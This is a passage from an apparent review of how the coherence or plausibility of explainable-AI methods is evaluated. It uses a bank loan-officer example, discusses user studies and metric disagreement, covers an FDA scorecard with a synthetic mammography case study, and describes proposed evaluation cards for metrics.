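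Explanation methods that agree can share the same errors. In a benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues, many popular methods identified important features no better than chance. Agreement between methods is therefore a poor substitute for a reference explanation, although disagreement can be a reason to check their settings.

### Ratings and comparisons by users

The most direct way to measure coherence is to ask people. Nauta and colleagues list 27 papers in which participants rated explanations and 12 in which they compared explanations from different sources, including explanations written by other people. Participants apply their own judgement, which is closest to the fact sheet's definition if they are the intended explainees. Crowd workers who imagine that they are loan officers may have quite different expectations from actual loan officers.

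Ratings depend heavily on the wording of the question. The papers' questions covered satisfaction, usefulness, fluency, relevance, sufficiency and trust as well as reasonableness. An officer could rate the true attribution as useful because the device was unexpected, and the false one as reasonable but useless. Averaging the answers would hide this difference. Ratings can also reflect whether participants agree with the prediction. An officer who thinks the bank should have approved the loan may find any reason for refusing it unreasonable.

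Comparisons avoid the problem that one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. If 15 of 20 officers chose the false ranking over the true one as closer to what they expected, this would be fairly good evidence of a real preference, because if all 20 chose at random, at least 15 would choose the false ranking only about 2% of the time. But a comparison only shows which ranking is closer to what the officers expected, and the one they chose could still be far from it.

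Critics say that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that reflect the model, according to Nauta and colleagues. This is a serious objection to using ratings to measure overall quality, but it matters less for coherence, because agreement with expectations is what the researcher wants to measure. The larger problem is that reading a convincing explanation may change people's memory of what they expected. The bank could avoid this by asking officers to rank the features before they see the explanation, then calculating the rank correlation and collecting a rating. If the two results conflicted, the officers' comments might reveal why.

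## Why a general criterion does not fix a test

The definition of coherence doesn't specify whose beliefs count, how to record them or how much agreement is enough, and each of these choices can change the result. For example, a bank that recorded its officers' rankings and ratings would have two measures of coherence, but another bank using the same definition could reasonably choose two different ones.

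### From the criterion to a score

To turn the criterion into a test of one method, an evaluator has to choose the explainee, find out what that person believes, put the beliefs and the explanation in the same form, choose a measure of agreement, set a threshold, and check that the score is related to something that matters. Three reasonable options for each of the first five steps would give 243 different tests.

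The officer, the applicant and the auditor have already given three different results for one attribution. People's ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and their cultural background, according to studies that Dembinsky and colleagues cite.

Another problem with asking people directly whether an explanation fits their beliefs is that their answers may mostly measure how much they like it. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including feasibility, trust and internal coherence. Nearly all the ratings rose and fell together, probably because people judged each explanation as a whole. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked five questions, including whether the explanation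 was plausible, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers.

Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict the ratings, and the models chose the correct level out of three up to 85% of the time. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that simulated participants can give meaningful results, because each setting is different. This doubt seems justified for coherence, since a model trained on those 206 people has no information about what a particular bank's officers believe.

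Metrics for counterfactuals usually leave out the explainee's beliefs, and researchers calculate what they call plausibility in different ways. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder's error, *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the distance from a reference population, and Liedeker and colleagues multiply the probabilities that two separate classifiers give to the new outcome. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) notes that existing methods typically don't let experts set constraints based on what they know, so plausibility depends on the data alone.

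Even when researchers start from a belief, they can translate it wrongly into a test. Schiller and colleagues discuss a study which assumed that a feature should count against a prediction if it makes the prediction uncertain. In their counterexample, a model relies on size to predict house prices. A very large house is unusual, so its size makes the prediction uncertain, but size is still an important reason for the predicted price.

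The result of a test also depends on how agreement is measured. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared "soft" and "hard" versions of the same metrics for matching heatmaps with reference annotations. A hard version typically divides the pixels into highlighted and unhighlighted ones, while a soft version uses their graded scores. On one group of synthetic data sets, switching between soft and hard versions changed which type of annotation two of the explanation methods matched best.

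A threshold is hard to set without knowing what a random ranking would score. In one test, Schiller and colleagues push a single feature far outside its usual range and check whether it moves up in an explanation of the model's uncertainty. They divide the change in rank by the original rank, so moving from fourth place to first scores 0.75, but moving from first to fourth scores −3. With the eleven features in their wine data, a random ranking would average about −0.65. Sampled Shapley values scored −0.50, close to chance, while LIME scored −2.01, much worse than chance. Someone who assumed that a random ranking would average zero would think both methods moved the feature down.

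Finally, a score may be unrelated to anything people care about. Liedeker and colleagues compared seven common metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at a modest 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Within the mushroom data, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, as strongly as −0.64. In the obesity data the correlations were mostly positive, and in the heart disease data none was significant.

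Some of these results may be due to chance. The study calculated 126 correlations within the three data sets, and about six would pass the usual 5% test even if no metric were related to any rating. With at most 30 counterfactuals per data set, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The meaning of the signs is also unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. They don't mention reversing the scale first, and if they didn't, the mushroom result would mean the opposite. Their main conclusion holds either way, because the direction of the correlations differs between data sets.

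### A test that two laboratories could repeat

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a counterfactual method agrees with its loan officers' beliefs about who repays. If every change in a counterfactual is necessary, undoing any one of them makes the model refuse the application again. Each change therefore gives two applications that differ in one feature, and the model approves one and refuses the other.

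An officer who doesn't know the model's decisions can look at the same pair and choose the applicant more likely to repay. The counterfactual agrees with the officer's beliefs if the officer picks the approved version in every pair. The table shows three invented counterfactuals for the refused applicant, who has four active loans.

| Counterfactual | Version the model refuses | Version the model approves | Officer's choice |
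|---|---|---|---|
| A different device | As submitted | Different device | No difference |
| Two fewer loans | As submitted | Two loans | Approved version |
| One fewer loan and €3,000 more income | Three loans, original income | Three loans, €3,000 more | Approved version |
| The same counterfactual, second pair | Four loans, €3,000 more | Three loans, €3,000 more | Approved version |

This officer finds the two counterfactuals about loans and income coherent, but not the one about the device. The auditor, who knows that the device tracks income, would probably accept all three. A method that looks for the fewest changes might return the device counterfactual, while one that suggests only financial changes would return the loan counterfactual. Both explanations would be faithful, because the laboratory has checked every pair with the model.

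Two laboratories could run the test in the same way if they agreed on these rules in advance.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Explainee | 40 loan officers with at least two years' experience who have never seen explanations of the model |
| Beliefs | Before seeing any explanation, officers answer "Who is more likely to repay?" with "the first", "the second" or "no difference" |
| Common form | One pair for each change, in random order; the laboratory removes and counts counterfactuals that don't change the decision or that include an unnecessary change |
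| Agreement | 1 if the officer picks the approved version in every pair, otherwise 0, averaged over 200 refused applications with ten officers for each |
| Threshold | At most 10 percentage points below the score of counterfactuals that other officers wrote for the same applications |
| Relevance | New officers see either coherent or incoherent counterfactuals, then predict the model's decisions on further applications |

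Officers never rate an explanation in this test, so their general impression of it can't affect the score. The laboratories would still need a few check questions, such as a pair in which one applicant earns twice as much as the other. Domnich and colleagues used a similar check, flagging anyone who thought changing one's place of birth was feasible.

The threshold uses other officers' counterfactuals because officers may disagree with each other, but the 10-point margin is still a judgement. The rate of chance agreement also depends on the number of changes in a counterfactual. An officer who answers at random will agree with a third of counterfactuals that have one change but only a ninth of those that have two, so the laboratories should report the two kinds separately.

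Results tend to match more closely when laboratories test more applications. If the true score were 80%, two laboratories with 50 applications each could easily differ by as much as 16 percentage points just because they drew different applications. With 200 each, that difference falls to about 8 points.

Under the last rule, a high coherence score could go with a poorer understanding of the model. All the counterfactuals are true, so any difference between the two groups would come from which true explanation they saw. If the new applications include pairs that differ only in the device, officers who saw only coherent counterfactuals will probably predict those less accurately, because they have not seen that the device matters.

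The test measures only whether officers agree with the direction of each change. An officer may agree that a 19-year-old earning €150,000 would repay and still find the suggestion absurd. Two other laboratories could ask about what the model would do instead of about repayment, and they would have an equally good claim to be measuring coherence.

### One property, two conclusions

Two recent papers take coherence from the same source, the Co-12 list, and reach opposite conclusions about measuring it. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present ProtoScore, a program that scores prototype-based explanations on seven of the list's twelve properties. They leave out coherence because they think it cannot be evaluated automatically, and they recommend user studies instead. ProtoScore averages its scores into a total, so a method could get an excellent total even if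 its prototypes make no sense to anyone.

In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) calculate coherence automatically. They applied up to five explanation methods to models that classify welding, machine vibration and heartbeat recordings, and measured coherence as the average cosine similarity between the methods' importance scores. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The average ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, depending on the model and data.

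Cosine similarity is often high for positive numbers, which may partly explain these high figures. Two long lists of random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Hahn and colleagues report random baselines for their other main tests but not for this one.

In their results, methods sometimes agreed without much evidence that they were right. On the vibration data, five methods had an average similarity of 0.83 for one model, but removing the segments they ranked highest lowered the model's performance no more than removing random segments did. The data may partly explain this, since 96% of the recordings belonged to one class and the model may have predicted that class almost every time. On the heartbeat data, the model for which removing segments had the clearest effect had a similarity of 0.71, while another, for which the effect was much weaker, had 0.87.

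Hahn and colleagues' measure doesn't involve anyone's prior knowledge, so it doesn't refute Monke and colleagues, whose reading is closer to the Co-12 definition. But calling coherence impossible to evaluate automatically is too strong. In the loan test, only collecting the officers' beliefs requires people, and a program could then do all the comparisons.

This confusion goes well beyond coherence. Timo Speith reviewed ways to classify evaluation methods and found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. These results are preliminary and come from a talk that Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar. Many of the terms overlap or mean the same thing, so there must be fewer distinct properties. Speith suggested paying more attention to what a study measures, such as whether it tests people's understanding of the explanation, the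 output or the model. The two versions of the loan test differ in a similar way, because one is about borrowers and the other is about the model.

### When metrics disagree or become targets

Metrics for the same property can disagree. Schiller and colleagues used two metrics for conveyance, a property they describe as closely related to coherence. Conveyance concerns whether an explanation of uncertainty points to the expected sources. One metric was the change in rank described above. The other compared each explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network.

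For individual cases, the correlation between the two metrics was close to zero. On pictures of handwritten digits, with one way of estimating uncertainty, the method that did best on the first metric did worst on a version of the second. On the wine data, however, both metrics ranked the same three methods above the other two. Metrics may therefore be useful for comparing methods on average but unreliable for a single explanation.

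Larger comparisons show similar conflicts for other properties. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* describes LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics in which conflicts between metrics made the rankings unreliable. Some apparent conflicts may be noise. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, the ranking of methods varied considerably between metrics, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting disagreements instead of combining them into one favourable conclusion. That seems right, provided researchers also report how uncertain each ranking is.

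A metric can also become unreliable once developers try to score well on it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) examined scores for rationales, the parts of a text that supposedly explain a prediction. Simple methods raised the scores substantially, sometimes almost to the maximum, without making the rationales more faithful in any reasonable sense. According to the paper, developers aren't to blame for this, because benchmarks are meant to make people try to score well on them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a score validated on existing systems can lose its validity later, because developers then build new systems to score well on it, and the relationship between score and quality may not hold for those systems.

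The loan test is easy to exploit in this way. If the bank stores the officers' answers, its program can list all the counterfactuals that work for an applicant and show the one that officers expect. The score would approach 100% wherever such a counterfactual exists. Every statement would be true, but officers would rarely learn about the device. Testing with new officers wouldn't help if they shared the same beliefs. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that developers of a metric describe such risks on a form.

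### What discussion, proof and component tests can settle

The qualitative discussion that Sokol and Flach defend would be most useful for coherence if it recorded the evaluator's decisions, including who the explainee is and whether the beliefs concern borrowers or the model. Another laboratory could then see why its results differed. But discussion alone can't determine which of two methods officers would find more coherent, and the loan test suggests that some parts of coherence can be measured. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that lists of properties such as the fact sheets don't provide specific metrics.

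In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) want researchers to define properties precisely enough to prove or test them. They used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of just 25 sampled answers.

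They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen had checked explanations against expert knowledge, which is a test of coherence, and only four had run a user study. Eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations. The survey was small and may have overrepresented people who like explanation methods, but it suggests that some practitioners treat coherence as a substitute for faithfulness.

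Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend three kinds of evaluation: proofs that a method has a property, automatic metrics, and studies of whether explanations help people with a particular task. For coherence, a developer could prove that a counterfactual method never suggests that an applicant earn less or become younger. A proof can guarantee that explanations follow written rules, but someone still has to find out whether the rules match what officers believe.

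They don't think studies should ask whether users find explanations plausible. They treat properties such as stability as hypotheses about what helps with a task. Under that approach, coherence would be worth measuring only if it predicted better performance, which is a good reason to include the last rule of the loan test. But whether coherence helps could depend on the task. Coherent counterfactuals might help officers explain refusals to customers but make the officers worse at noticing that the model uses the device. Some explainees also have no task to perform, such as a refused applicant who only wants to know why, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself.

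Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately and then together, as software engineers do. In the loan case, one test would check whether the search algorithm finds changes that reverse the decision. Another would check whether officers understand the table or sentence that presents them. Tests of the whole system would take place in the setting where the bank plans to use it. A bad result would then be easier to trace. If officers understand a counterfactual that passed the first test but still reject it, the cause is more likely to be the model or their own beliefs than an error in the explanation method.

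Sokol and Vogt are optimistic in thinking that their framework makes it easy to tell a model that relies on a spurious pattern from a user with a mistaken mental model. Testing the explanation method can confirm that the device changed the decision, but finding out whether the device predicts repayment requires data on borrowers.

They also suggest that a new counterfactual method needs only algorithmic tests, including tests of some properties that matter to users, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. The evidence of thorough testing is weaker than they imply. Domnich and colleagues cite a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, in which only 21% of the studies included user evaluations and 7% used them to compare methods. Coherence also depends on what a counterfactual recommends, not just on its form. Loan officers who are comfortable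 with counterfactuals may still reject one about a phone, so if a new method chooses different features, its explanations need to be compared with the officers' beliefs.

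## Scorecards with measurements and cards for metrics

The coherence entry on LIME's fact sheet is one sentence without a number, so it gives readers little to check. Researchers have since proposed two ways to make such entries more testable. One records an explanation method's measured results on a particular task. The other documents the metric behind the results, including how it can mislead.

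### A scorecard for medical devices

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, took the first approach. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and they designed a card to accompany the explanations that an AI device gives to doctors. The descriptive part of the card has four sections:

- The overview gives the method's name, type and source, and the software that implements it.
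- The context of use names the audience, the task and the model.
- The limitations and recommendations cover the method's assumptions, the cases where it fails and advice on using it.
- The validation setting describes how the researchers designed the evaluation, including any user studies.

This card describes a method used with one model for one audience, whereas LIME's fact sheet describes LIME in general. A coherence score on the card therefore applies to a particular group of explainees. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), the later journal version by Lago and colleagues, also requires the software's version number. This would help with a method like LIME, whose default settings differ between toolkits.

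The second part of the card reports scores on four criteria, which evaluators test in a fixed order. On the card, coherence is called plausibility and faithfulness is called fidelity.

| Order | Criterion | What it measures | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistency | Whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the input, such as noise or a slight rotation | Existing images |
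| 2 | Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what experts would mark | Existing images with annotations |
| 3 | Fidelity | Whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its output | Existing images and the model |
| 4 | Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps doctors with the task | Doctors |

Usefulness includes clinical relevance and interpretability. An explanation is clinically relevant if it addresses what matters for the task, such as the dense tissue when a doctor is judging breast density. It is interpretable if a doctor who is not an AI expert can understand it. Lago and colleagues suggest comparing doctors' speed and performance on the task with and without the explanation. Such studies are expensive, so a method has to pass the first three tests before any doctor sees it.

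### The mammography case study

Lago and colleagues tried out the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They had trained a detector on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, and it separated images with and without lesions perfectly. For the case study they used 5 mm lesions, so that the detector would make some mistakes.

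The comparison covered two kinds of heatmap, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. Eigen CAM finds the main patterns in the network's internal activity, which gives a fairly general picture of what the network responds to. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the prediction.

To test consistency, Lago and colleagues changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, then compared the heatmaps before and after. The similarity scores varied noticeably although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. They attribute this variation to the explanation methods, which is plausible. But a detector can remain accurate while relying on different parts of the image, and a faithful heatmap should then change. One of their examples also rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is a fairly large change.

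To measure plausibility, Lago and colleagues drew a square around the heatmap's highest point and calculated its overlap (IoU) with a square around the lesion. Ablation CAM scored significantly higher than Eigen CAM. If the two squares are the same size, a sideways shift of half their width reduces the IoU to 1/3, and a shift of a full width reduces it to zero. The rest of the heatmap doesn't affect the score, so the measure is closer to the pointing game than to a comparison of whole regions. They also used the detector's accuracy in calculating plausibility, but both methods explained the same detector, so this shouldn't have affected which one did better.

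No radiologist marked these images, so the score measures how well the heatmap agrees with the lesion's true position. This assumes that a radiologist would expect the heatmap to be there. Lago and colleagues note that radiologists also look at the surrounding tissue and suggest recording their eye movements to find out which areas they consider.

To test fidelity, they either randomized layers of the network or masked the area around the heatmap's highest point, then made a new heatmap and checked the detector's accuracy. Masking the area marked by Ablation CAM lowered the detector's accuracy, but masking the area marked by Eigen CAM did not, so they concluded that Ablation CAM was more faithful.

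The masking result is reasonable evidence for this conclusion, but it partly repeats the plausibility result. If a method marks the lesion more often, masking the marked area will also remove the lesion more often, and the detector can't find a lesion that has been removed. The changes in the heatmaps are harder to interpret. In one example, masking left the prediction unchanged but altered the heatmap a great deal, which Lago and colleagues count as a sign of higher fidelity. It could equally mean that the heatmap had marked an area the detector didn't need. According to the journal version, a loss of accuracy after such changes can have several causes.

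The study set no thresholds. Lago and colleagues say that each application needs its own and that developers must justify them. This is sensible, since a screening tool and a teaching tool may need different standards. But a method cannot pass or fail a test without a threshold, so the fixed order alone doesn't ensure that two manufacturers would apply the tests in the same way.

### Should plausibility come before fidelity?

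Lago and colleagues test plausibility early to check that an explanation fits a human perspective. They think an implausible explanation may offer little insight, even if it reflects the model well. But they also describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using the patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that marks this information is faithful but implausible, and the manufacturer needs to see it.

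Suppose a detector relies on the lesion in 60 of 100 scans and on a printed tag in the other 40. The manufacturer tries two explanation methods and requires 80% on both criteria.

| Method | Scans where it marks the lesion | Scans where it marks what the detector used |
|---|---|---|
| Marks whatever the detector used | 60% | 100% |
| Marks whatever looks most like a lesion | 90% | At most 60% |

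Each method fails one of the two tests, so neither reaches the doctors, whichever test comes first. But the order affects what the manufacturer learns. If plausibility comes first, the manufacturer drops the faithful method without measuring its fidelity, and may blame the method for the strange heatmaps. If fidelity comes first, the faithful method passes, and its low plausibility then suggests that something is wrong with the detector.

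Saving doctors' time is a good reason to test usefulness last, but it doesn't help to decide which of the other two tests should come first, since both use existing data. The simplest solution is to run both tests on every method and report both scores. Lago and colleagues say that evaluators should measure the two independently, which is hard to reconcile with stopping after the first failure.

The risk is smaller if the manufacturer already knows what the detector uses. Real mammograms rarely come in pairs that differ only in whether they contain a lesion, but researchers can produce such pairs synthetically and check whether the detector's output changes. If the output clearly depends on the lesion, a heatmap that marks something else is probably unfaithful as well as implausible.

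### A card for each metric

A scorecard can report a plausibility of 0.4 without explaining how far anyone should rely on it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* proposes a separate form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for researchers to complete when they introduce a metric. It draws on eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and identifies five recurring problems:

1. Researchers introduce metrics without declaring which properties they measure.
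2. They report results without the context in which those results are valid.
3. Few of them test how sensitive or stable a new metric is.
4. They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
5. Many metrics have no available code.

One of the surveys found close to a hundred metrics. It also found that papers sometimes used one name for different calculations, or several names for the same property. Another survey found that researchers rarely measure whether users' mental models match the system.

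The card has twelve fields in four sections. The first section identifies the metric, the property it measures and its level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. The second covers the context and the metric's assumptions. The third covers code, validation evidence, known failures and gaming risk, meaning the ways a method could score well without having more of the property. The fourth covers related metrics, what to do when they disagree, and general limitations. Researchers can mark a field as not applicable if they explain why.

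The paper includes a completed card for Deletion AUC, the deletion metric from the study of brain scans. The card lists the assumption that the replacement for a removed feature, such as a black or blurred patch, is meaningful and doesn't break the model. Under gaming risk, it describes a method that picks features whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, so the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. Under known failures, it mentions correlated features, because the model may still use one after the other is removed.

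These warnings are useful, but the card presents a high score as good, whereas lower scores are better under the usual convention, which was used in the study of brain scans. A reader who combined the card with that study's results would rank the methods backwards. The template has no field for a metric's formula, range or direction, and adding one would probably have exposed the problem. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit that implements many of these metrics, mention that the original papers sometimes lack a mathematical definition.

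### A completed card for overlap with an annotated region

The same form can document a coherence metric. The table below applies it to IoU, the overlap between a heatmap and a marked region.

The entry for the central assumption comes from the online metrics catalogue of the German research centre DFKI, according to which such comparisons take accurate predictions as a sign that the model used the intended evidence. For the validation evidence entry, Quantus recommends scoring a random explanation as a control.

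In the earlier picture, where the dog covers a fifth of the pixels, highlighting a random fifth would give an IoU of about 0.11. If the dog covered 60% of the picture, highlighting everything would give 0.60. A score of 0.5 could therefore be impressive for a small object but lower than what highlighting the whole picture would score for a large one.

| Field | Entry for IoU |
|---|---|
| Metric name | Intersection over union between a heatmap and an annotated region; from 0 to 1, higher means more overlap |
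| Target property | Coherence with the expectations of whoever marked the region |
| Grounding level | Functionally-grounded, because nobody reads the explanations |
| Evaluation context | Heatmaps for single images; state the model, the data and the annotators' instructions |
| Assumptions | The annotators marked what the explainee would expect; a model that predicts correctly uses that region; the threshold for highlighted pixels is reasonable |
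| Implementation | Available in several toolkits; state the version and all settings |
| Validation evidence | Scores for a random heatmap, a fully highlighted picture and a second annotator, plus results at several thresholds |
| Gaming risk | A program that outlines objects without consulting the model could score close to 1; a developer could choose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Known failure cases | The model relies on something outside the region; the region fills most of the picture; the heatmap correctly marks only a small part of the object |
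| Related metrics | The pointing game uses only the highest point; faithfulness metrics may rank methods differently |
| Disagreement handling | Give priority to faithfulness when auditing a model; use IoU to judge how surprising the explanations will be |
| Limitations | Does not measure faithfulness and should not decide alone which method people see |

The IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold could extend the highlighted area of the same heatmap from the dog's head to half the dog and some grass, which would double the IoU. Software doesn't remove this choice. EXPLICAD, a program from an FDA laboratory, calculates the overlap between an annotated box and a box drawn from the heatmap, but users have to write the function that draws the second box themselves in the *User Guide*'s example. Two laboratories could therefore run the same program on the same heatmaps and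 report different scores.

### How the forms compare

Each form describes something different, so the two newer ones complement the 2020 fact sheet more than they compete with it.

| | Explainability Fact Sheet (2020) | FDA researchers' scorecard (2025) | XAI Evaluation Card (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An explanation method, in theory or as software | A method used with one model for one task | A metric |
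| Who fills it in | Preferably the method's designers, though others can | Presumably the device's manufacturer | Researchers who introduce the metric |
| What a coherence entry would contain | A discussion of how the method takes account of the explainee's beliefs | A plausibility score, with the audience and the reference explanation | The assumptions, gaming risk and known failures of a coherence metric |
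| What a reader could check | Whether the method's design fits the description | Whether a repeat of the measurement gives a similar score | Whether the metric behaves as described, for example on a random explanation |

A reader of the bank's coherence entry would need both the score and the metric's card. The score might be the average rank correlation between the explanations for 200 refusals and the loan officers' lists. From the card, the reader would learn that random rankings score zero on average, and that a bank can raise its score by comparing refused applicants with an approved one who used the same device. The card would contain nothing about the bank's own explanations.

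Both forms leave open whose beliefs should count. The scorecard requires users to name an audience, and the metric's card requires them to state assumptions, but a manufacturer could truthfully name radiologists as the audience and still use a box that no radiologist drew. The mammography study did almost exactly this, for good practical reasons.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tests of AI systems in general. It proposes a form with 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, what data it contains, how it works and how reliable it is, and includes completed forms for three well-known tests of image recognition, programming and conversation. The form could also describe an evaluation of explanations, though it has no specific place for an explainee's beliefs.

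### Use by regulators, standards bodies and journals

There is no clear sign that any regulator, standards body or journal requires either card. The FDA scorecard comes closest to official use because its designers work at the agency, but the journal version carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy. The notes to the EXPLICAD code, which FDA calls the *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, describe it as part of the agency's catalogue of regulatory science tools. According to FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, these tools fill gaps where standards do not yet exist, and the agency has not evaluated whether they suit any specific use. A manufacturer could submit EXPLICAD's plausibility scores with a new device, but would still have to argue that the scores are meaningful.

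Official forms in Europe cover other subjects. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for documenting models, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers training data. The international standards body ISO has published a technical specification, TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), on methods for meeting the explainability needs of different groups. Another standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO, 2025), provides a common vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems. Its topics include comparisons with alternatives and measures of performance, and a developer could probably report a coherence score under one of those topics.

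*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* suggests starting with workshops and adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. A language model could draft the factual fields, leaving researchers to write about gaming risk and known failures. According to the paper, the strongest way to enforce the card is for reviewers to require it, but easier templates could persuade some researchers to use it voluntarily.

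Experience with other documentation gives some reason for doubt. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined public reporting on 635 AI benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in their scheme. They add that forms that must be filled in by hand have historically not caught on. A metric for explanations may be easier to document than a benchmark for AI models, but its developers would have no stronger incentive to do so.

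Reuel and colleagues therefore build their cards automatically from published sources. This would work for a metric's name, code and reported scores, but a program could not recover who the annotators were, or what they thought they were marking, unless the researchers had written it down.
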